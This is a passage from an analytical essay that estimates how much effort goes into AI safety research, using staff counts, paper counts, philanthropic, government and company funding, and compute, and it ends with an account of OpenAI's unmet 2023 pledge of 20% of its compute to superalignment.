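In eight of the nine cases the share falls or stays the same. But it falls steeply only in the top row, where the 21% figure assumes that DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010. The bottom row better fits a recollection that the entire field had 30 people in 2015, and in that row the gap nearly disappears. The growth gap is therefore plausible but poorly established. Better staff figures for past years, even from a dozen of the older organisations, would do more to settle whether it exists than another count of the whole field today.

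An undercount by the same proportion every year wouldn't change these growth rates. If every yearly figure for safety were half the true one, the true starting share would be 4% instead of 2%, and it would shrink at the same rate. All of the figures leave out automated agents.

### What a headcount leaves out

Counting in FTE gives a student in the first month of a fellowship the same weight as a researcher who supervises a team of ten, as long as both work full time. This matters more in AI safety than in older fields because so many people are entering at once. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field in 2026. If a fifth of them found jobs in technical safety, they would add 400 to 500 FTE to the roughly 600 in the 2025 count. Employers already complain that there are too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. The influx would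 increase the headcount by two thirds or more while making that shortage worse.

Researchers also differ a great deal in how much they produce. The 2022 count included an attempt to measure this on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work. The compiler fitted a standard rule for scientific authorship known as Lotka's law:

$$Y = \frac{C}{X^{n}}$$

Here $Y$ is the number of people who wrote $X$ posts, $C$ is the number who wrote exactly one, and $n$ sets how quickly the numbers drop. With $C$ at 80 and $n$ at 2.3, the values that fitted six months of posts, 80 people wrote one post, 16 wrote two and only 2 wrote five. In this model, doubling the number of people at every level doubles the number of posts, so headcount is a fair guide to growth as long as the mix of people stays the same. An influx of beginners changes the mix. (Posts are a crude measure in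 any case, since one good one can be worth more than twenty others.)

Counts by organisation mostly leave out part-time work. In the 2025 list, an academic who spends half the year on new alignment methods counts as zero, unless they belong to a group the compiler recognised as a safety group, in which case they may count as one.

Staff who change teams are even harder to track. OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, had about 20 members in 2023, according to its co-leader Jan Leike. In the 2025 list, the whole company has 15 safety FTE. An outsider can't tell from these two numbers whether people left the company, joined a product team, or continued the same work in a team whose name the compiler didn't recognise. When a researcher moves from a non-profit institute to a frontier company, the total for the field stays the same, but the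 researcher may gain access to unreleased models and far more computing power.

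## Counting papers

Companies keep their payrolls private, but research papers are public and come with dates, names and employers, so they can be counted instead. A paper is an output, so using papers to measure effort assumes that a safety paper takes about as much work as any other. If safety researchers made up 5% of a field and each published twice as many papers as their colleagues, their share of the papers would be 9.5%. Papers also appear months after the work, and the count misses people who publish nothing, such as engineers who rerun tests before a release.

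### Safety articles in all AI research

The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles came out between 2017 and 2022. That was 2% of all AI research, although safety research grew by 315% over the period.

ETO counts research as safety research if it focuses on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This covers alignment, bias, explainability, monitoring and robustness, meaning whether a system still works on unfamiliar or malicious inputs. It leaves out research agendas, studies of the field itself, philosophical arguments about what fairness means and most work on privacy. Policy papers are less likely to qualify. ETO made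 the definition broad on purpose, and warns that its figures may not match what readers with a narrower definition would count as safety research.

ETO had more than a million articles to sort, too many to read, so it trained a classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety or not. Other researchers at the centre labelled 256 of them again using the same written definition, and their labels matched the first ones 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules, most of them based on keywords, venues or dates, and used them to roughly label a larger set of articles. A statistical model trained on those rough labels did the final sorting.

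When ETO tested the model against the staff's labels, staff had also labelled 73.1% of the articles it flagged as safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the articles that staff had labelled as safety (its recall). The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total count. If both rates held for the whole database, about 21,900 of the 30,000 flagged articles would be correctly flagged and the model would have missed another 5,500, for a true total of about 27,500.

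The rates may not hold across the whole database, because safety articles are rare there and ETO drew some of the labelled articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports about 400,000 computer vision articles, 32% of the total, which implies about 1.25 million AI articles. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce about 12,000 false positives, or two fifths of the 30,000. The count also covers only public research with an English title or abstract, so it misses much Chinese work.

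A first update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, still about 2% of the total. The latest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The matching figures for all AI articles imply a total of about 1.85 million, so the safety share is about 3%. Some of the rise from 2% is rounding, since 30,000 out of 1.25 million is already 2.4%. ETO has also revised the underlying data, so the real increase may be small.

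The same division works for countries and companies:

| Authors' country or employer | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% |
| IBM | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% |
| Meta | 124 | 1,746 | 7.1% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |

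The gap between the United States and China also appeared in earlier figures. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) gave ETO's shares for 2017 to 2021 as 5% for the United States and 1% for China. IBM's lead over Meta and Microsoft shows how broad the definition is, because a company can score well by publishing on bias and explainability even if it does no work on systems that might escape human control.

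### Safety papers at the main conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three yearly conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis, covers all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety, meaning risks from frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

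| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row is incomplete because NeurIPS meets at the end of the year. The number of safety papers will rise when NeurIPS is added, but their share should change less, because the three conferences have had similar shares. Assuming NeurIPS accepts 6,000 papers, the share for the year would be 8.9% if 10% of them were about safety, and 7.6% if 6% were.

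The compilers describe the growth in the share as roughly 25-fold. Small errors could change this multiple a lot because it starts from nine papers. If the language model had missed five safety papers in 2019, perhaps because researchers then used different words for the same problems, the share would have grown 16-fold. The growth since 2023 is based on many more papers and is hard to attribute to misclassification. The number of safety papers increased tenfold in three years, even with one conference missing, while the number of accepted papers nearly doubled.

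A headcount of safety organisations would miss the people who wrote most of these papers. The compilers searched the full texts for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to one of them, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers the compilers could retrieve from 2026. They estimate that the search misses about a tenth of affiliations, which is too few to change the result much. Either the 2025 count of about 600 technical staff leaves out many part-time contributors at universities, or many of these papers are further from the field's central concerns than the safety label implies, and probably both are true to some extent.

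### Why 2% and 8.3% can both be right

Most of the gap between ETO's 2% and the conferences' 8.3% comes from the years they cover. ETO's first estimate pools 2017 to 2022, before most of the growth, and the 8.3% is for 2026 alone. In the four years that the two counts share, safety papers were 114 of the 16,042 papers at the conferences, or 0.7%. For 2019 to 2024, the period of ETO's latest data, ETO's share is higher, at about 3% compared with 1.9% at the conferences.

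This is because ETO's definition includes fairness, explainability and reliability, which the conference count classifies separately. The venues probably lower ETO's share, however, because its total includes a lot of applied work, and few of those articles are likely to be about safety. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical applications alone at roughly 10% of English-language AI research.

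Here is how the two sets of rules would treat five invented papers:

| Paper | ETO | Conference count |
|---|---|---|
| A way to explain why a model flagged a chest X-ray | Safety | Reliability and explainability |
| A test for racial bias in a credit-scoring model | Safety | Ethics and fairness |
| A preprint on detecting deception that no conference accepted | Safety | Missing |
| An agenda for research on supervising very capable models | Left out | Probably safety |
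| An essay on whether AI systems have interests of their own | Probably left out | Safety, under AI welfare |

The classifiers would also give different results for some papers that both definitions cover. ETO's model relies heavily on keywords, while a language model can draw on what an abstract is about. The conference compilers publish their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each safety paper, so readers can dispute individual decisions.

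A single borderline topic, such as training on human feedback, can change either count substantially. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 preprints on this topic in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time the method was standard practice. The 2025 figure is more than twice the 744 safety papers at all three conferences that year. Counting every paper on human feedback as safety research would show a boom in the field, but much of that work would be ordinary product development.

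### What companies publish and what they keep secret

Neither count is a good measure of research at the frontier companies, whose papers make up a tiny part of each total. Finke (2026) studied these companies directly in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collecting 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model estimated from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, and Finke rounded each estimate to yes or no.

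Finke then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke was most surprised by the fall, and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company is mostly a legacy of 2023.

The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so relabelling one post would move a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. The three companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly do. Finke also points out that the items aren't equivalent, since a paper on DeepMind's index is a smaller event than a post on a company's blog.

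A more basic problem with Anthropic's figure is that Finke's program did not search the separate alignment blog where the company publishes much of its safety research. A reader commenting on Finke's analysis listed 15 missing items, 14 of them research, and said there were many others. Several, including one on how models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, date from 2025, when Anthropic's safety share was supposedly in decline. The charts don't show how much the omission matters, but if, hypothetically, 40 of the 86 posts were about safety, adding the 14 research items would raise the share from 47% to 54%. If those items all dated from the last year or two, they could remove the decline. Finke accepted the correction and planned a second version.

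A better search would not solve the main difficulty, which another commenter raised. Companies publish a good deal of their safety work, but they rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better frontier model. The published share therefore overstates the share of effort. If $s$ is the true safety share, and a company publishes a fraction $p_S$ of its safety work and $p_C$ of everything else, then

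$$\text{published share} = \frac{s\,p_S}{s\,p_S + (1-s)\,p_C}$$

If a company devotes 5% of its research to safety and publishes 80% of that work but only 10% of the rest, safety makes up about 30% of its published research (0.04 divided by 0.135), which is six times the true share.

Only the ratio between the two publication rates matters, so an outsider who could estimate the ratio could work backwards. Suppose a company's published share is 30%:

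| How much more readily it publishes safety work | True safety share |
|---|---|
| Equally | 30% |
| Twice | 18% |
| Four times | 10% |
| Eight times | 5% |
| Sixteen times | 3% |

Nobody outside the companies knows the ratio, and it probably differs between them. DeepMind does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models and can be published without helping its competitors. A second company might also devote 5% of its research to safety, along with 45% to language models and 50% to science. If it published 80% of the safety work, 10% of the language model work and 70% of the science, safety would make up about 9% of its published research. It would look far less committed to safety than the first company, despite devoting the same share of its research to it.

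Changes in secrecy can also create false trends. If the first company had once published 20% of its other work and later cut this to 5%, safety's share of its published work would have risen from 17% to 46% without any researcher changing projects. This could explain some of OpenAI's apparent improvement.

There is decent evidence that secrecy has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, model sizes or dataset sizes for several of their largest systems. The average score on an index of how much developers reveal about their models fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to be published about six months late, in which case anyone counting papers could wait for them, but the commenter replied that most of this work never comes out. Safety work may be getting harder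 to publish too. Finke knows safety researchers at DeepMind who say permission has become harder to get. If this is widespread, the bias in paper counts is smaller than secrecy about capabilities alone would suggest.

Comparing papers with staff is one possible way to measure the bias. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large developers.

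Companies would have to publish safety work about 3.6 times as readily as other work for a true share of 5% to appear as 16% of papers. That is plausible, but the staff figure includes salespeople and lawyers. If only a third of the staff were researchers, a safety team with 5% of the staff could be 15% of the researchers, which would leave hardly any gap. The 16% also mostly reflects DeepMind, which accounts for 63% of the companies' papers once the credit is divided.

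### How unevenly the papers are spread

A safety share doesn't show which safety problems the papers address. At the three conferences, four of the 17 topics account for 73% of safety papers: interpretability, alignment training, robustness against deliberate attack, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Interpretability has 657 papers. AI control, the study of ways to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, has nine. Five papers are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior.

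Delaney found a similar pattern in company research up to July 2024, after sorting the 80 papers into nine approaches. Model organisms, safety by design and the safety of several interacting AI systems had few papers or none, and Delaney expected companies to gain little incentive to study them. There were no papers on AI control. Those findings are now dated, and the small number of conference papers doesn't prove that the topics are still neglected, because researchers often publish elsewhere. One of the posts missing from Finke's count of Anthropic's work, for example, was about a model organism.

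Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while universities produced most of the work on ethics and bias. In a keyword search of titles and abstracts, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with a group of high-risk issues in deployed systems, including medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Just six company papers were about effects on users' behaviour, and none of those covered addiction or emotional attachment to a chatbot.

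Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Both may well contribute, but a keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and companies have reasons not to disclose harm their products cause. The database contains four papers on moderation and filtering. Companies moderate and filter their chatbots' output every day, so the number of papers is a nearly useless measure of effort in this case.

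## Counting money

Counting money can capture moderation, filtering and other work that never becomes a paper, but public records of safety funding vary widely by source. Philanthropists publish many of their grants, governments announce programmes, and companies mostly do not disclose their safety budgets.

### Philanthropy

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025, cites earlier estimates of about \$9 million for the whole field in 2017 and between \$10 million and \$50 million in 2020. By 2023, Open Philanthropy alone was giving about \$46 million a year to AI safety.

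Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and greatly increased its giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of \$168 million in 2024 and \$351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations). The funder expected to commit over \$1 billion in 2026, and committed \$352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

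Other published figures for the same funder and year differ. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives \$157 million for technical AI safety alone, up from \$46 million in 2024. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field, gives \$400 million, based on public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. These figures can all be right because they cover different sets of grants. Coefficient's giving more than tripled in 2025 under the narrow definition and doubled under the wider one. Comparing the narrow figure of \$46 million for 2024 with the wider figure of \$351 million for 2025 would wrongly suggest an almost eightfold rise.

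The bulletin also covers the smaller funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | \$400 million | \$1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | \$60 million | \$350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | \$35 million | \$30 million |
| Macroscopic | \$30 million | \$100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | \$10 million | \$20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | \$250 million |
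| Others | about \$20 million | about \$30 million |
| Total | about \$550 million | about \$1.8 billion |

With Coefficient's own \$351 million in place of the \$400 million, the 2025 total is about \$500 million.

The 2026 column is much less reliable. For Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, the bulletin's compiler estimated the figure by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced \$130 million in grants, and the rest of its \$250 million is an extrapolation. Its programme also covers AI's impact on young people, which many counts of safety work would leave out. Funders' own forecasts can also change within months. In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but a few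 months later the organisation expected it to nearly triple.

### Governments

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. If the money lasted three years, it came to about £33 million (\$45 million) a year.

The institute also created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research on alignment. It started with £15 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* later put the total at over £27 million, including \$7.5 million (about £5.6 million) from OpenAI. Philanthropists and other companies also contribute, so only part of the total is government money. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing and expert support. At an average of £500,000, the fund would pay for about 54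 projects.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, announced \$20 million for AI safety over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied \$5 million of that, which leaves \$7.5 million a year from the government. A full count would also include part of the budgets of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the British institute, and the European Union's AI Office. It would not include their whole budgets, because both also do work that many people would not call safety research, such as writing standards or enforcing the law.

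Funding for ordinary university research is even harder to count. The funding overview's best guess for academic money from outside the usual safety funders was about \$1 million a year, but its model's range ran from \$220,000 to \$64 million. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much general work on robustness and transparency counts as safety.

### What companies spend on safety

Without published budgets, outsiders have to work from staff numbers. The overview uses this rule:

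$$\text{safety spending} = \text{safety staff} \times \text{average salary} \times 2$$

The doubling covers payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and computing. It is a compromise between two non-profits' tax returns: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. For DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture, the rule gave a combined \$32 million a year, with a range of \$19 million to \$54 million. (The overview does not apply it quite consistently, since it puts the median salary at Anthropic at \$360,000 and the total cost per employee at \$600,000, not \$720,000.)

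The 2025 list includes 85 safety staff across Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Employing them would cost \$45 million at the overview's costs per employee, or \$170 million at \$2 million each.

Computing costs could change the result even more. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* acknowledges that frontier companies probably spend far more on computing than non-profits do, which would make the doubling too low. Anthropic's computing for research cost roughly \$4.1 billion in 2025. If safety work used 1% of that computing, its share cost about \$41 million, more than the \$24 million that the overview's method gives for all 40 of the company's safety staff. At 5%, its share cost about \$205 million.

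The leading companies' safety spending in 2025 could therefore be from about \$45 million to several hundred million. Adding about \$500 million from philanthropy and perhaps \$50 million to \$100 million from governments gives a total of very roughly \$600 million to \$1 billion. Most of the philanthropic money is commitments, and some of the money in the total is counted twice.

### Promises, long grants and double counting

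Some pledged money is never spent. The FTX Future Fund, which belonged to a cryptocurrency exchange, awarded about \$32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. The overview therefore leaves out grants made after 1 August, and warns that even \$32 million may be too high.

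Organizations can also leave money unspent after they receive it. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, received a cryptocurrency donation worth \$665 million. Counting it as safety spending in 2021 would have greatly overstated that year's spending. One commenter on the overview expected the institute to spend well under \$30 million in 2024. The overview excludes the donation from its yearly totals.

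Grants that run for several years cause a subtler error. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced over \$70 million for Redwood Research over two years and \$68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, over three. A count by date of announcement puts all \$138 million in 2026, although the two organisations would have only about \$58 million a year to spend. If a funder pays out every grant in equal parts over $n$ years, starting in the year it makes the grant, its spending in year $t$ is

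$$\text{spending}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\text{commitments}_{t-k}$$

If Coefficient committed \$168 million, \$351 million and \$1 billion over the three years to 2026 and paid each grant evenly over three years, it would spend \$506 million in 2026, about half of what it committed that year. With two-year grants it would spend \$676 million. Counting commitments as spending causes the largest error when funding is growing fast, which is also when people are most interested in the figures. The error disappears if commitments stay level, because payments from old grants make up for the unpaid part of new ones.

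The same money can also be counted once by the giver and again by the receiver. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project could count as company spending, as part of a British government programme and as income at the universities that do the research. Adding up all three would turn £5.6 million into £16.8 million. Smaller funds also often get their money from larger ones. The overview subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supplied about half of that fund's money. Lightcone Commons, a new fund in the bulletin's 2026 column, gets its initial money from several donors, including Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient.

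Counting all the money at one point in the funding chain avoids double counting. Totals taken at the source show who pays for safety work, while totals taken at the final spender show who does it. The final spender is usually the better choice for comparisons with staff numbers or computing, because that organisation employs the people and runs the experiments.

### What companies spend on research

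Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars and each category's share of the company's expenses.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
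| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included with staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Research compute is the largest item at all three companies, and at both Chinese companies it costs more than twice as much as the entire staff. A safety budget that covers only salaries therefore leaves out what is probably the most expensive part of research. The research compute row includes safety spending as well as capabilities spending, because safety researchers also run their experiments on that compute.

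The Chinese figures come from documents the companies published for their initial public offerings (IPOs). For Anthropic, Epoch relied on press reports of the company's projections and called the result somewhat speculative. Anthropic's accounts have since become public in its IPO filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), based on an early look at the prospectus, gives \$7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025 and \$12.65 billion for total operating expenses.

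Epoch's figure of \$6.8 billion for all compute was therefore only 7% too low, but its figure for total costs was 23% too low. About half of the \$2.95 billion gap in the total is a \$1.5 billion legal settlement, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) lists among the year's costs. Some of the rest may be depreciation, since Epoch started from a measure of losses that excludes it. A legal settlement isn't capabilities research, so the error matters less for measuring safety and capabilities effort than its size suggests.

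The accounts also show how much of a company's spending is not for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's total operating expenses were about \$17 billion. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that \$3.17 billion of that went on sales, marketing and partnerships, mostly in fees to cloud companies that resell its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least \$5.93 billion of the \$8.95 billion compute bill went on training, research and internal use. Internal use presumably includes office work that staff do with the company's models, so this figure is a little wider than research. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split or how much safety teams get.

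The public figures for OpenAI are coarser. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives total costs of \$34 billion for 2025, from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. That total includes the cost of serving ChatGPT's users, so it would be a poor denominator for calculating the share spent on safety.

### Why data centres are the wrong total

Comparisons of safety with capabilities sometimes use capital expenditure on data centres, because the figures are public and large. Capital expenditure is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings and chips. Only some of it supports research, and that portion is spread over several years.

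Suppose a company spends \$10 billion on a data centre that will last five years, and uses 40% of it for research. Research then accounts for \$800 million of the cost each year. If the company also pays its researchers \$200 million a year, its annual research spending is \$1 billion, and an annual safety budget of \$40 million is 4% of that. The same safety budget is 0.4% of the \$10 billion spent on the data centre. Safety researchers may also use the data centre, but in the second calculation their share of its cost appears only in the denominator.

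Adding up capital expenditure across an industry also causes double counting. Cloud companies build data centres and rent them to AI companies, which record the rent as an expense. Nearly half of OpenAI's \$34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, so adding Microsoft's construction budget to OpenAI's costs would count some of the same computers twice.

Anthropic rents most of its computing, so the nearest equivalent to capital expenditure is what it has agreed to pay its suppliers. Tom's Hardware counts about \$800 billion in deals that run as late as 2036, and estimates that the five largest would cost \$103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver the capacity. These totals combine minimum payments, upper limits and estimates, and Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. The next table uses a hypothetical safety budget of \$100 million a year at a company with Anthropic's finances.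 Its first row assumes that half of Epoch's \$2.9 billion figure for staff and other costs was spent on research.

| Denominator | Amount | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending in 2025 (partly assumed) | \$5.55 billion | 1.8% |
| All operating expenses in 2025 | \$12.65 billion | 0.8% |
| Five largest compute deals, yearly average | \$103 billion | 0.1% |
| All compute deals, full length | \$800 billion | 0.01% |

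The share falls by a factor of more than 140 without any change in the safety budget. The same thing happens across the industry. The Center for AI Safety newsletter mentions a *Financial Times* report on a "\$3 trillion AI building boom". If that money were spread over four years, the \$500 million from philanthropists would be 0.07% of a year's construction. This percentage would barely change if every frontier company doubled its safety team, so it is useless for judging whether companies are taking safety more seriously.

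Ratios of capabilities spending to safety spending have the same weakness. If Anthropic's safety team is counted at \$24 million, the ratio is about 170 to 1 using research compute alone, about 530 to 1 using total operating expenses, and about 33,000 to 1 using the full list of compute deals. None of these is the true ratio, because the \$24 million includes almost none of the compute that safety work uses. Any published ratio for the leading companies relies on an estimate of their safety spending. Readers cannot check a ratio published without that estimate and its source, and should not repeat it. The choice of total matters just as much for targets, such as the call for companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

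### Turning money into researchers

To compare money with staff numbers, one divides it by what a researcher costs:

$$\text{researchers} = \frac{\text{yearly spending}}{\text{yearly cost per researcher}}$$

A budget of \$100 million pays for 500 researchers for a year at a wage of \$200,000 each, but only 50 at \$2 million. Both wages are realistic, because Coefficient Giving says that some people it tries to recruit could earn "millions of dollars a year" working on safety at big AI companies.

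Comparisons between non-profits and frontier companies therefore depend heavily on whether effort is measured in money or people. If a company spends \$100 million on 50 safety researchers and a group of non-profits spends \$50 million on 250, the company accounts for two thirds of their combined spending but only a sixth of the researchers.

The dollar count would be right if each company researcher achieved ten times as much as each non-profit researcher. Some may, but high pay is weak evidence of it. Companies compete for the same people to work on capabilities, so wages partly reflect what those people could add to a product. Part of any difference in output may also come from access to models and computing. OpenAI argues that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing, but concedes that they have no such advantage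 in many other kinds of research. A researcher who needs unreleased models may get much more done inside a company, but one who works on mathematical theory probably won't.

Within one company, converting between people and money matters much less. If safety and capabilities researchers earn the same and use the same amount of compute, the safety share is the same whether it is measured in people or in money. The two measures differ when one group earns more or, more likely, gets more compute per person.

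Wages also understate what a researcher costs. At a salary of \$200,000, \$100 million would fund 500 researchers if wages were the only cost, but 250 if the total cost is twice the salary, as in the overview. With the ratios from the two non-profits' tax returns, it would fund about 310 or 150. The extra cost is far greater at frontier companies. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At the rate of the first half of the year, its compute for research and internal use cost over \$2 million a year per employee, counting lawyers and salespeople. A budget that covered a company researcher's salary but not this compute would leave them very little to run experiments on.

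Growth in funding also overstates growth in labour when the cost per person rises. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing. If its commitments grow from \$351 million to \$1 billion while the yearly cost of a researcher rises from \$400,000 to \$600,000, funding nearly triples, but the labour it can buy slightly less than doubles, from about 880 person-years to about 1,670.

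The conversion also provides a check on the funding totals. Without the 90 people at the big AI companies and the 50 at the British institute, the 2025 list has about 960 full-time equivalents, including those in policy and advocacy. The \$500 million from philanthropists comes to about \$520,000 for each of them. That is somewhat high for organisations that mostly pay non-profit wages, although computing and trainee stipends would account for some of it. Either the list is missing many people, or organisations will spend part of the money in later years. The mismatch is much larger for 2026, when \$1.8 billion at \$400,000 each would pay for 4,500 people, about four times as many as the whole 2025 list. The field has almost certainly not quadrupled in a year, so organisations will probably spend a good part of that money in 2027 or later.

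## Counting compute

Safety and capabilities teams compete more directly for compute, the processing power that chips supply, than for any other input. An hour of chip time used to train the next model can't also be used for a safety experiment. Compute is also the largest research expense at the companies whose spending Epoch AI has broken down. The share of compute that goes to safety would therefore reveal a good deal about a company's priorities.

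The best-documented attempt to set that share in advance is a promise OpenAI made in 2023. It went badly, partly because OpenAI never explained how to count the compute it had promised.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The plan called for a lot of compute because the team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a vast scale.

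OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. For the *Fortune* investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

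According to these sources, the team got its chips through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but senior staff routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

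Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The first account suggests that a falling-out between executives was to blame, while the second suggests that the company never budgeted for the compute it had promised.

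The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s questions. Leike, however, wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", though he gave no figure. According to Tech Brew, a technology news outlet, the *New Yorker* reported in an April 2026 investigation that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

It is unclear which total and which months the 1% to 2% refers to. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 was equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If the 1% to 2% refers to that capacity, the team had the equivalent of 1,000 to 2,000 H100s, or 40 to 80 for each of 25 members. That is more than many university researchers have, but only a twentieth to a tenth of what a 20% share would have provided.

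### Which work the pledge covered

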